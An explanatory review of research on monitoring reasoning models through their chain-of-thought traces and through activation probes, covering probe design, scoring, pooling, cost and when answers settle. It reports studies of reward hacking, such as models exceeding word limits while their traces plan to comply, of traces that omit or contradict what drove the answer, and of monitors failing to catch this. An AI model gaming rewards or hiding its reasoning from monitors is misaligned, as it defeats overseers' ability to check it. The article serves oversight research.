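# Activation probes on reasoning models as a complement to reading their reasoning traces

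## Reasoning traces, activations and probes

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. Earlier language models could also reason aloud when prompted, but reasoning models differ in their training, which uses reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. The score usually depends on the final answer, and the trace is not graded directly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that a trace may therefore contain things that training has removed from the answers, such as an intention to cheat.

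Overseers therefore use trace monitors. A trace monitor is a person or, more often, a second language model that reads the trace along with the request and flags anything suspicious. The system can then block the response, substitute a safer action or pass the case to a human reviewer. OpenAI runs trace monitors on its frontier models and on the agents it deploys internally, partly to catch reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring rule instead of doing the task. Trace monitors are usually compared with action-only monitors, which have access to outputs and tool calls but not the trace. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that trace monitors can work far better.

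### Why read the trace

The first reason is that people can understand it. Models learn language from human writing and mostly keep using words in their ordinary senses when they reason. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" in their traces before doing so.

The second reason is how these models compute. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes each token through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. In the standard design, the transformer, results can pass up the stack and across to later tokens, but not from a high layer back to a low one. The model can return a result to the bottom of the stack only by writing a token, which it then takes as input. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack allows must therefore go through the written text. On a hard enough task, the model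 needs its trace as working memory, which a monitor can read.

Korbak and colleagues note limits to this. Only some of the reasoning is guaranteed to appear in the trace, so the incriminating part may happen elsewhere, and some dangerous acts may need little reasoning at all. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that monitoring works best against harms that require complex reasoning and will miss harms that do not.

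Their paper, with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, recommended trace monitoring but warned that it might not last. Heavier reinforcement learning could make traces drift from readable English. Grading the traces themselves could teach models to write traces that merely look good. New architectures could let models reason internally, without text. For a while, the evidence was fairly encouraging. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built a broad set of tests and found most frontier models fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models have trouble controlling what they write in a trace, which makes deliberate concealment harder.

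In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and a much larger set of tasks that the model can complete with no trace. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its traces remain legible. Press reports suggested that Astra uses a "looped" transformer, which can do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. If the reports are right, the design loosens the limit on unwritten reasoning that the argument from hard tasks depends on.

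### Three ways a trace can mislead

A reasoning trace can omit something that changed the answer. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, added irrelevant details to requests to seven reasoning models. For instance, a question about which flight to book mentioned that people had criticised an airline's labour practices. When a detail changed a model's behaviour, they gave the trace to a monitor, along with the exact detail to look for. If the user had ordered the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so, the monitor detected 60–94% of the shifts, because the order itself showed up in the trace. When the same detail was a casual aside, detection fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of four kinds of task and by 11 in a third, but stayed near its ceiling in the fourth. On everyday choices, a system prompt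 like one a developer might add to reduce bias cut detection from 16% to 5%, and the bias remained. For the three Claude models, the monitor saw only a summary of the trace, which may have left out some mentions of the detail.

Whether a trace reveals a detail's influence also depends on where the detail came from. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, planted signs of a user's preferences either in the user's message or in material that a tool returned, such as an email. In all 15 open-weight models they tested, traces less often recorded a decision to tailor the answer when the preference came through the tool. This is a problem for overseeing agents, which get much of their information from tools.

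Still, an overseer can learn a good deal more from a trace than from the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) covers 10,506 cases in which open-weight models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the hint was mentioned in the trace but not in the answer; in 11.8%, it was mentioned in neither. Young searched for keywords, which misses paraphrases and counts any mention of a hint, even when the trace doesn't give it as a reason for the answer.

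A defender of trace monitoring might reply that many of these questions were easy, so the model hardly needed a trace and had no occasion to work through the influence in writing. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested that reply on hard problems, among them the diagnosis of thyroid disease from patient records. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of the right diagnosis without a trace. Then they deleted one entry from the record and sampled the model again, a thousand times or more. The arithmetic is simple. If the model is right in 50% of runs with the entry and 40% without it, then at least a fifth of the correct runs owe something to that entry:

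(0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.20.

For the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers by this measure, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The two entries almost never appeared in the traces as reasons, yet most of their influence came through the reasoning before the answer settled. When the researchers left that reasoning unchanged and added the entries only at the point where the answer had settled, they recovered about 7% and 14% of the full effect, respectively.

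The tasks were harmless and the models fairly small, but the result still narrows the argument from hard tasks, because a trace can be undependable even when the model needs it to reach its answer. Bürger and colleagues suspect that traces become dependable only when what the monitor is looking for takes many consecutive steps of reasoning. Duzan and Stickland's results partly support this. When they split the irrelevant detail into a chain of facts that the model had to piece together, the share of shifts detected on everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%.

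Training can also cause models to omit things from their reasoning traces. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of models from the same starting point, one with a reward that matched the task and one with a reward that did not. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the faulty reward favored exceeding it. The models learned to exceed the limit every time, in some cases writing three times the permitted length, while still planning in their traces to stay within it. Across three tasks and three models, the chain-of-thought monitor flagged an average of only 18% of the reward-hacking runs. The models reasoned about the prompt's instructions but learned to follow the reward, even though nobody had graded the traces or asked for concealment.

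The word-limit case also shows a second fault, a trace that contradicts the final response. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) had a simulated user challenge correct answers over eight rounds without offering new evidence. When the user asked "Are you sure?" about where tonsillar tissue is found, the trace returned to the correct option, C, but the model answered D. On general-knowledge questions, the model Qwen3-32B eventually abandoned the correct answer on 12% of items. In 50.7% of those (confidence interval 39% to 62%), the trace still reached the correct answer when the response first went wrong. In a more serious example from *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), the trace contained a plan to avoid harmful content, but the response encouraged suicide. An automatic safety classifier flagged the response but not the trace.

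How often this happens depends heavily on the task. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) found no inconsistent traces in three models on a test of misaligned agents, and markedly more on questions that required a single-letter answer. Contradiction is the easiest of these faults to catch, since a monitor that has both texts can compare them.

Third, a trace can continue after the model has settled on an answer. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues describe a Qwen model that solved a problem about ice-cream flavours, then checked its work 13 times without changing the answer. Any reader can see that the answer was settled in that case, but other traces give no such sign. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that on easy questions they could often recover the final answer from the model's internal state well before a trace monitor could find it in the text. *When Reasoning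 Traces Become Performative* (2026) sorted some 168,000 mismatches between trace and internal signal, and plausible steps written after the answer had stabilised were by far the most common kind. Each such step may be true, but it gives the misleading impression that the answer depended on it.

Even when a trace has none of these faults, a monitor can fail because the task is too hard for it to judge. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore argues that showing a trace to be accurate does not show that anyone can use it. Many researchers have relied on traces without showing either. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 and estimated that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on treating the trace as an account of the model's reasoning.

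### Activations and probes

The text is only a small part of what a model computes. At every layer, for every token, the model produces a list of numbers, typically thousands of them, called an activation. A trace of 2,000 tokens in a model with 60 layers therefore produces 120,000 activations. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can save them, but a customer who uses it through a company's interface normally can't. Boppana and colleagues saved the activations for every layer and every token of the responses they studied.

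A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. Researchers collect labeled examples, such as 500 traces that ended in a wrong answer and 500 that ended in a right one. They record the model's activations on these traces and fit the classifier to predict the label from them, without changing the model. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results; in this example, a high total means the answer is probably wrong. Other designs differ mainly in how they combine activations from the many tokens of a long trace. A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples, so if wrong answers tend to follow longer traces, it may learn to detect length. A probe that works shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

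### Scoring a probe

Two measures recur in this literature, and a toy example illustrates both. Suppose five traces are bad (B) and five are harmless (H), and two probes each rank all ten from most to least suspicious.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First probe | B | B | H | B | B | H | H | B | H | H |
| Second probe | H | B | B | B | B | B | H | H | H | H |

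AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Five bad and five harmless traces make 25 pairs. With the first probe, the top two bad traces each outrank all five harmless ones, the next two each outrank four, and the last outranks two. The probe therefore ranks 20 of the 25 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.80. The second probe's only mistake is to rank one harmless trace above all five bad ones. This gets five pairs wrong, so its AUROC is also 0.80.

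An overseer choosing between the two probes would want to know their recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of bad cases a probe catches when its alarm threshold flags a stated share of harmless cases. If the overseer can tolerate no false alarms, the first probe catches two of the five bad traces, a recall of 40%, and the second catches none. If one harmless trace in five may set off the alarm, the first probe's recall rises to 80% and the second's to 100%. In practice, the tolerable rate is far lower than one in five. Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, a million harmless requests produce 10,000 false alarms, so a probe with a respectable AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be practical.

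Gema and colleagues had a capable language model read reasoning traces and answers and judge whether each answer had followed a planted preference. The model reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, at most about 0.02 higher than when it saw only the answer and its context.

Given figures like these, a probe could help a good deal, but whether it does depends first on what it is trained to detect. Researchers have trained probes to detect an answer the model has already settled on, a correct answer, a statement the model believes is false, a harmful output still to come, and an influence that the trace leaves out. Success at one of these is not evidence of success at another. A probe must also add something for a reader who already has the trace. In tests by Ivanova and colleagues, probes often beat a language model that read the trace, but so did a simple classifier based on word frequencies. A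 probe's usefulness also depends on how well it works beyond its training examples, and whether it still works once developers train the model against it.

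## How a probe for a long trace is built

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) used a very simple probe to test whether a model's activations during reasoning can predict a harmful response. They gave open-weight reasoning models harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border, and let each model write a trace. They then cut the trace after every sentence, made the model respond from that point, and had an automatic judge label the response safe or unsafe. A trace of 40 sentences yields 40 examples, each pairing the trace up to a cut with the label of the response from that point.

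The label comes from the model's behavior. A trace full of warnings about the law still gets the label "unsafe" if harmful instructions follow it. Boppana and colleagues instead labeled each partial trace with the answer the model gave at the end of the full trace. The two methods give different labels whenever the model later changes its answer, so a probe trained with the first method predicts what the model would do now, while one trained with theirs predicts what it will do eventually.

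Probes for other targets need other labels. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) looked for the steps a solution depends on. They deleted steps from correct solutions and counted a step as important if the model could not solve the problem without it. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) looked for false statements and took most labels from the conversation itself. If a tool returns one result and the assistant then reports another, the report is false whichever model wrote it. This let them assemble 163,016 transcripts and reuse them for nine models. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

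### From an activation to a score

Next comes the choice of which activations to keep. At 4,096 numbers each and two bytes per number, the 120,000 activations of a 2,000-token trace fill about a gigabyte. Chan and colleagues kept only the last layer's activation at the final token of each sentence. On these they fitted a logistic regression, the standard form of linear probe:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

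Here h is the activation, w holds the weights, w·h is the weighted sum and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ maps w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability p of an unsafe response. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average penalty, which is −log p for an unsafe example and −log(1 − p) for a safe one, so the penalty is largest for confident mistakes.

A linear probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred training examples can fit almost any labels, including random ones. Chan and colleagues therefore first reduced each activation to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the training activations vary most. Their data also had up to three unsafe examples for every safe one, so a probe that labeled every example unsafe could be right 75% of the time. To counter this, they gave more weight to errors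 on the rarer class.

An even simpler recipe needs no optimization at all. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked models yes-or-no questions and recorded the activation at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They averaged the activations that preceded a final "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

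w = μ_yes − μ_no.

The result is the difference-of-means direction, w. Each new activation was scored by its cosine similarity with w, which is high when the two vectors point the same way, regardless of their magnitudes.

Both recipes use the activation at one token at a time, but that activation also reflects the text before it. When Nikankin and colleagues recomputed the activations of a reasoning step without the question and the earlier steps, their probe's accuracy dropped by 10 to 20%. Still, one activation contains only a compressed version of the earlier text. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that combining activations across a text, known as pooling, recovers information that isn't fully present at any single position.

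### Pooling over tokens

The simplest method is mean pooling, which averages the activations over all tokens and applies the probe to the average. For a linear probe, this gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. Every token counts equally, so a telling phrase in a long trace can have little effect on the score.

An attention probe learns how much each token should count. It has two lists of weights, q and v. The first sets the token's share, and the second plays the part of w:

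a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_s exp(q·h_s)

score = Σ_t a_t (v·h_t) + b.

The shares a_t are positive and add up to 1. Many versions have several such pairs, called heads, and add up their results.

To see the difference, suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is large where the model states a conclusion, in both harmful and harmless traces. At those tokens, the second is positive if the conclusion is harmful and negative if it is not. At other tokens, the second is noise. Let v = (0, 1), q = (1, 0) and b = 0, and take a harmful trace of three tokens.

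| Token | Activation h | v·h | Share under mean pooling | Share under attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, −1.5) | −1.5 | 0.333 | 0.018 |
| 2 | (4, 2) | 2 | 0.333 | 0.965 |
| 3 | (0, −0.5) | −0.5 | 0.333 | 0.018 |

The mean-pooled score is (−1.5 + 2 − 0.5) / 3 = 0, and σ(0) = 0.5, which favors neither class. Putting more weight on the first number would not help, because that number is the same in harmless traces. The attention probe gives the second token a share of e⁴ / (e⁴ + 2) ≈ 0.965. Its score is 0.965 × 2 − 0.018 × 1.5 − 0.018 × 0.5 ≈ 1.89, and σ(1.89) ≈ 0.87.

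Attention can be diluted too. If the trace had 300 tokens and the other 299 resembled tokens 1 and 3, the informative token's share of the attention would fall from 96% to 15%. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, where they built probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read users' prompts rather than reasoning traces, but length causes the same problem. An attention probe trained on short prompts missed 10% of attacks in short prompts and 88% of attacks buried in very long ones. A mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts.

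Training on long prompts cut the attention probe's miss rate to 1.3%, but took 22 times as much compute. Kramár and colleagues instead chose a design that takes an attention-weighted average within each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Trained only on short prompts, it missed 3% of long attacks. Taking a maximum can also cause more false alarms on long prompts, because every extra token is another chance for one. One variant, which kept the single highest token for each of its 20 heads, flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

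More flexible pooling does not always produce a better probe. The research group EleutherAI compared designs on two collections of classification tasks. Mean pooling did better than reading the last token on one collection and worse on the other. Attention probes with eight heads mostly did better than mean pooling. They had no clear advantage over last-token probes where those did well, even though an attention probe can in principle learn to put all its weight on the last token. Results also vary with the random starting point of training. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this by averaging the scores of three attention probes trained from different starting points.

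### When one token is enough

Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on traces cut at random places to predict the model's eventual answer to a multiple-choice question from any point in the trace. It was right 88% of the time, compared with 32% for a linear probe on single tokens and about 28% for chance. However, single activations were enough for Chan and colleagues to predict safe and unsafe responses better than the text-based monitors they tried.

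The most likely reason is position, since a linear probe applied anywhere in a trace must use the same weights on a comma, half a chemical formula and the words "so it must be B". Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model does not keep its answer available at every token. Sentence endings are more uniform, and in their main test Chan and colleagues read activations at the end of the whole trace, just before the response. Cox and colleagues always read the activation at the same colon, and could predict the final answer from it alone on most of their tasks.

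*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) adds more direct evidence. A direction fitted at the last token did worse when the researchers applied it to every token and kept the highest score. Activations at other tokens have different averages and spreads, so the direction no longer fits. The experiment doesn't show whether a direction fitted on all tokens would have done better.

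The targets also differ. A linear probe needs some common feature to find, and refusing and complying mean much the same thing from one request to the next, whereas option C is a different claim in every question.

Some of the gap may come from how the probes were trained. Boppana and colleagues trained the linear probe with settings they had tuned for the attention probe. Kramár and colleagues did something similar on a set of 12 public tasks, and their linear probe reached a median AUROC of only 0.81, while logistic regression had reached 0.94. Low numerical precision can also make a probe look weak. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* reports an average-pooled probe that first appeared to perform near chance for this reason. The scores for the two classes ran into the thousands and differed by about 1, but at that size the number format could only represent values 8 to 16 apart, so the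 difference was lost in rounding. A weak result for a simple probe is therefore poor evidence that the activations lack the information.

### Reading many layers and tokens at once

Researchers differ in which layers they read. Chan and colleagues used the last layer, Kramár and colleagues used one from the middle, and Nikankin and colleagues used all of them. In DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues could read the answer only from about layer 20 upward. To avoid depending on one layer, Hollinsworth and colleagues used six, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. They built two probes that combine these layers across all the tokens of the last user-assistant exchange.

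The axial probe is itself a small transformer. Its input is a grid of activations, with a row for each token and a column for each of the six layers. The probe compresses the activation in each cell to 256 numbers. It then mixes information along the token axis, with each token drawing only on earlier ones, and afterwards along the layer axis. It repeats these two mixing steps four times and reads its score at the final token. Working along one axis at a time saves computation. For 1,000 tokens, attention within rows and columns compares about 6 million pairs of cells, while comparing every cell with every other would take 36 million.

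At each token, the covariance probe joins the six activations end to end and compresses them to 64 features. It then computes each feature's average over the tokens and the covariance of each pair of features, which measures whether the two rise and fall together. These values don't depend on the order of the tokens. Suppose one trace has feature values (1, 1) and (0, 0) at its two tokens, and another has (1, 0) and (0, 1). Mean pooling gives (0.5, 0.5) for both, but the covariance is +0.25 in the first and −0.25 in the second. A linear classifier on the averages and on 256 learned summaries of the covariances gives the final score. The approach comes from the interpretability company Goodfire, which found that covariance pooling strongly outperformed mean pooling on models of DNA.

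Covariance and axial probes are much larger than linear ones. For Qwen3.5-397B, a linear probe on one layer has 4,097 parameters, the covariance probe has 3.2 million and the axial probe has 7.3 million. On held-out examples from the same collection, the two larger probes reached AUROCs of 0.997 and 0.998, compared with an average of 0.925 for single-layer linear probes. Their advantage was usually smaller on new tasks.

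### Asking a follow-up question

Hollinsworth and colleagues also changed what the probe reads. After the model has responded, they append a user's question, "Did you respond truthfully?", and write the assistant's reply themselves. They run the model once with "Yes." and once with "No.", score both versions with the probe, and subtract:

contrast = score("Yes.") − score("No.").

If the response was a lie, "Yes." is a further lie and should score higher. If the response was honest, "No." is the false reply.

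The subtraction removes whatever the subject matter adds to both scores. Suppose a false reply normally scores +1 and a true one −1, but a conversation about fraud raises both scores by 2. An honest response in that conversation gets 1 for "Yes." and 3 for "No.", while a dishonest response about cooking gets 1 for "Yes." and −1 for "No.". The two responses have the same "Yes." score, but subtracting the "No." score gives −2 for the honest response and +2 for the dishonest one.

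For agents, the researchers ask questions to which "No" is the lie, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and reverse the subtraction. The wording of the question mattered a great deal for the smallest model, where a probe's AUROC on one agent test varied by up to 0.33 between questions. For models in the same family with at least 9 billion parameters, it varied by at most 0.06.

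The follow-up also gives even a single-token probe a standard place to read. But when a new user turn arrives, the standard formatting for two of the three model families in the study deletes earlier reasoning, so the model processes the follow-up without its trace. Also, only 5.5% of the training transcripts contain reasoning. In this form, the method therefore mainly tests responses and actions.

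### Splitting the data and choosing the threshold

The 40 examples that Chan and colleagues get from one trace have similar activations and often the same label. If a researcher shuffled all the examples and set 20% aside for testing, about 32 of those 40 would go into the training set and 8 into the test set. The probe could then score well by associating features of the smuggling question with its label, without having learned anything about harm. Every trace and fragment from one question must therefore go into the same set. Chan and colleagues tested on held-out prompts. Hollinsworth and colleagues, who made several variants of many conversations, kept all variants of a source prompt together.

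As a further check, Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random labels. It scored 28%, about chance, and they take this as a sign that their real probe reads the answer out of the activations rather than working it out. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because no probe can predict random labels on new questions, however much it computes. A probe able to solve the questions would also have scored about chance.

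A researcher also has to choose among layers, designs and training runs without using the test set. If none of a model's 40 layers carries any information about the label, each layer's probe will get about 50 of 100 two-way test questions right, give or take 5. If the 40 results were independent, the best would average about 61. Neighboring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller, but it is always in the probe's favor. Both Boppana and colleagues and Cox and colleagues report the layer that did best on test data. Their strongest results are too far above chance to be explained by this selection, though it could account for small differences between models or layers.

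The remedy is a third portion of the data, called the validation set. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starts, kept the run with the lowest validation error, and only then measured its test error. If they had picked by test error instead, all ten designs would have looked better, and one design's measured error would have halved from 0.045 to 0.022. For their simpler probes, Hollinsworth and colleagues averaged all layers with a training loss below 0.6 instead of choosing one layer. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, and all six layers met the cutoff.

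The alarm threshold needs the same care. Kramár and colleagues set it on validation data by minimizing a weighted error, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks. They then applied it unchanged to deliberately different test data. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their 1% false-positive threshold on the same harmless steps they used to report results. An overseer could not do that in advance, so the recall they report may be hard to match in use. They set thresholds for the competing monitors the same way, so the comparison between detectors is more reliable than the absolute figures.

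### Running cost

A probe needs little extra computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Qwen3.5-397B uses about 17 billion parameters to process each token, and a linear probe on one layer adds about 4,000 multiplications. Kramár and colleagues show that attention probes don't need to recompute anything for earlier tokens, even though each token's share of the attention changes with every new token. For each head, the system keeps two running totals, Σ exp(q·h) and Σ exp(q·h)(v·h), adds each new token's terms to them, and divides the second by the first.

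A language-model monitor has to process the whole text again, which can double the cost of a service if the monitor is as capable as the model it monitors. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a monitor built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a comparable error rate. They also combined the two, relying on the probe when its score was very low or very high and sending the remaining cases to the language model. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap.

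Follow-up questions reduce the saving because the model must process each question and both replies. If the formatting deletes the reasoning, the model must also reprocess any text that came after it. A probe fits the activations of one model, so developers also have to collect activations and train a new probe for each new model.

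## Whether the answer is settled before the reasoning is written

Forced answering shows what a model would answer partway through its reasoning. Researchers cut the trace, add the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and let the model complete the sentence. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) repeats this after every step, which gives a trajectory of answers. The commitment point is the first cut where the forced answer matches the model's final answer.

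Researchers draw this line in different places. In the following invented example, the model's final answer is C and the correct answer is B.

| Cut after step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | A | C | B | B | C | C | C |

By the definition above, the model commits after step 1, although its forced answer then changes twice. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, requires stability: the answer must hold at the cut and at every later one. Applied to the eventual answer, that rule gives step 4. But Dalton counts only correct answers, so this trace would never count as committed. *Drop the Act* (2026), which trains models to write less surplus reasoning, uses the first cut that yields the correct answer. Here that is step 2, and everything after it counts as performative even though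 the model later abandons B. Only the stability rule fits the idea that the rest of the trace no longer matters, and a researcher can apply it only once the trace is complete.

The commitment point shows whether a model keeps writing after its answer has settled, but not whether the written steps entail the answer or caused it. *Drop the Act* points out that a valid proof can include a long restatement after commitment, while a short invalid proof may have none. A model that has memorized 7 × 8 = 56 can write a valid derivation that played no part in its answer, and a faulty step can lead a model to an answer that doesn't follow from it. A reader can check the logic from the text alone, but finding out whether the answer depends on a step requires changing the step and seeing whether the answer changes.

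### Reasoning Theater

Boppana and colleagues compared their attention probe with forced answering and a trace monitor as ways of predicting a model's eventual answer from an unfinished trace. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text up to the same point and either named the option the model was leaning towards or abstained. They tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of four-option questions, MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. MMLU-Redux is a corrected collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, and many of the questions mainly require recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

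On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answers both predicted the final choice well from the start of the trace, earlier than the monitor did. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had put more than 90% on option B before the trace began, and its confidence didn't change. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call the gap between the monitor and the other two methods performativity, but say they don't mean to accuse the models of deception.

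To measure it, they compared how fast each method's accuracy rises over the trace. If a probe's accuracy climbs steadily from 0.8 to 1 while the monitor's climbs from 0.2 to 1, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, a difference of 0.6. They fitted smooth curves to the measured accuracies and averaged the difference in slope over the trace.

| Model | Questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
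|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For R1, the gap nearly disappears on hard questions. For GPT-OSS, about half of it remains, so difficulty explains only part of it. The measure also ignores any constant lead, since two parallel curves score 0 however far apart they are, and the probe was still somewhat ahead on GPQA-Diamond. The monitor was also instructed not to solve the question itself, so the gap shows how much the text had revealed. A reader who knew the subject could have predicted many of the easy answers sooner.

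Model size has a similar effect to difficulty. Averaged over the whole trace, probes on distilled versions of R1 predicted the final MMLU answer 55% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters, 64% at 7 billion, 72% at 14 billion and 73% at 32 billion, compared with 88% for R1. This is probably because small models have to work out answers that large ones can recall. The comparison is a little rough, because the distilled models are Qwen models trained on R1's output, and the probes for the two largest worked only at some layers.

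Traces also contain moments when the model appears to change course, such as "Wait" or "Aha". If these were for show, they should be just as common when the answer is already settled. Of 522 R1 traces, Boppana and colleagues identified 215 in which the probe's confidence started above 90% and never fell below it. Those traces had 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. These moments are therefore associated with uncertainty, although Boppana and colleagues overstate this in their abstract when they write that the moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's reading. It is less clear whether the moments closely follow those shifts. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were twice as common soon after a shift, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed with the length of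 the window.

A probe that reads the answer early can also save computation. The system stops the trace once the probe's confidence passes a threshold and answers with the probe's prediction. The headline savings are up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, at similar accuracy. At a 95% threshold, R1 saved 68% of its tokens on MMLU-Redux while keeping 97% of its usual accuracy, and 33% on GPQA-Diamond with no loss of accuracy. GPT-OSS saved 61% on MMLU-Redux while keeping 95% of its accuracy, and 26% on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 98%.

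### How early other models commit

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence in traces from three smaller reasoning models working on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. Confidence usually rose in one jump, and they placed the commitment boundary at the sentence with the largest rise. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on a set of competition problems, that rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Gemma 4 26B often reached the boundary after only 13–23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

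They conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty, which seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues. But they reached this conclusion after excluding every question the model could answer correctly without a trace. We would expect the most performative reasoning on those questions, so their data could not show the full effect of difficulty.

On some tasks, such as telling whether a string contains an even number of ones, a model has little chance to commit early because it has to count to the end. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that the answers to such problems became readable only about one step before the reasoning finished. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tested its models for performative traces and found that, in nearly all of them, the probability of the final answer kept rising as more of the trace became available. By contrast, in *When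 Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026), models often favored their eventual answer early and kept writing because the format required more lines.

### What a forced answer measures

All these estimates assume that interrupting a model reveals the answer it currently holds, which Dalton gives a reason to doubt. Three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 worked through four- and six-digit additions, and Dalton forced an answer at each step. Before any working, the models could often give the correct sum. Their forced answers became much worse after the first few steps and recovered only near the end. Halfway through, at most 18.8% of trajectories in any condition were stably correct. The models probably still had the information, but interrupting a calculation leaves a partial result as the latest number in the text, which can pull the forced answer towards it.

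*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) shows the same weakness with a planted error. At 90 points where the model had the correct answer, the researchers inserted a sentence announcing a mistake and giving a wrong result. When forced to answer at once, the model gave the wrong result 64.4% of the time, but when allowed to continue, it ended with the correct answer in 93.6% of runs, almost the same as the 94.4% without the insertion.

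An answer can also look settled when it isn't. *VERS* (2026) counted an answer as settled once four forced answers in a row agreed, typically after about 540 tokens. That answer was correct 39.5% of the time, 13.7 percentage points less than when the model continued reasoning. When the reasoning was closed at the same point but the model wrote its own response, accuracy was only 3.9 points lower than with continued reasoning. Much of the 13.7-point gap therefore came from forcing the answer abruptly, but the later reasoning did help, especially where the settled answer was wrong.

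Scalena and colleagues placed their boundary using finished traces, but a system that has to decide when to stop has only the text so far. They also trained a probe to make that decision, and it saved up to 55% of the tokens. On some tasks absent from its training data, the probe fired before the boundary in about a fifth of traces.

### Whether the steps cause the answer

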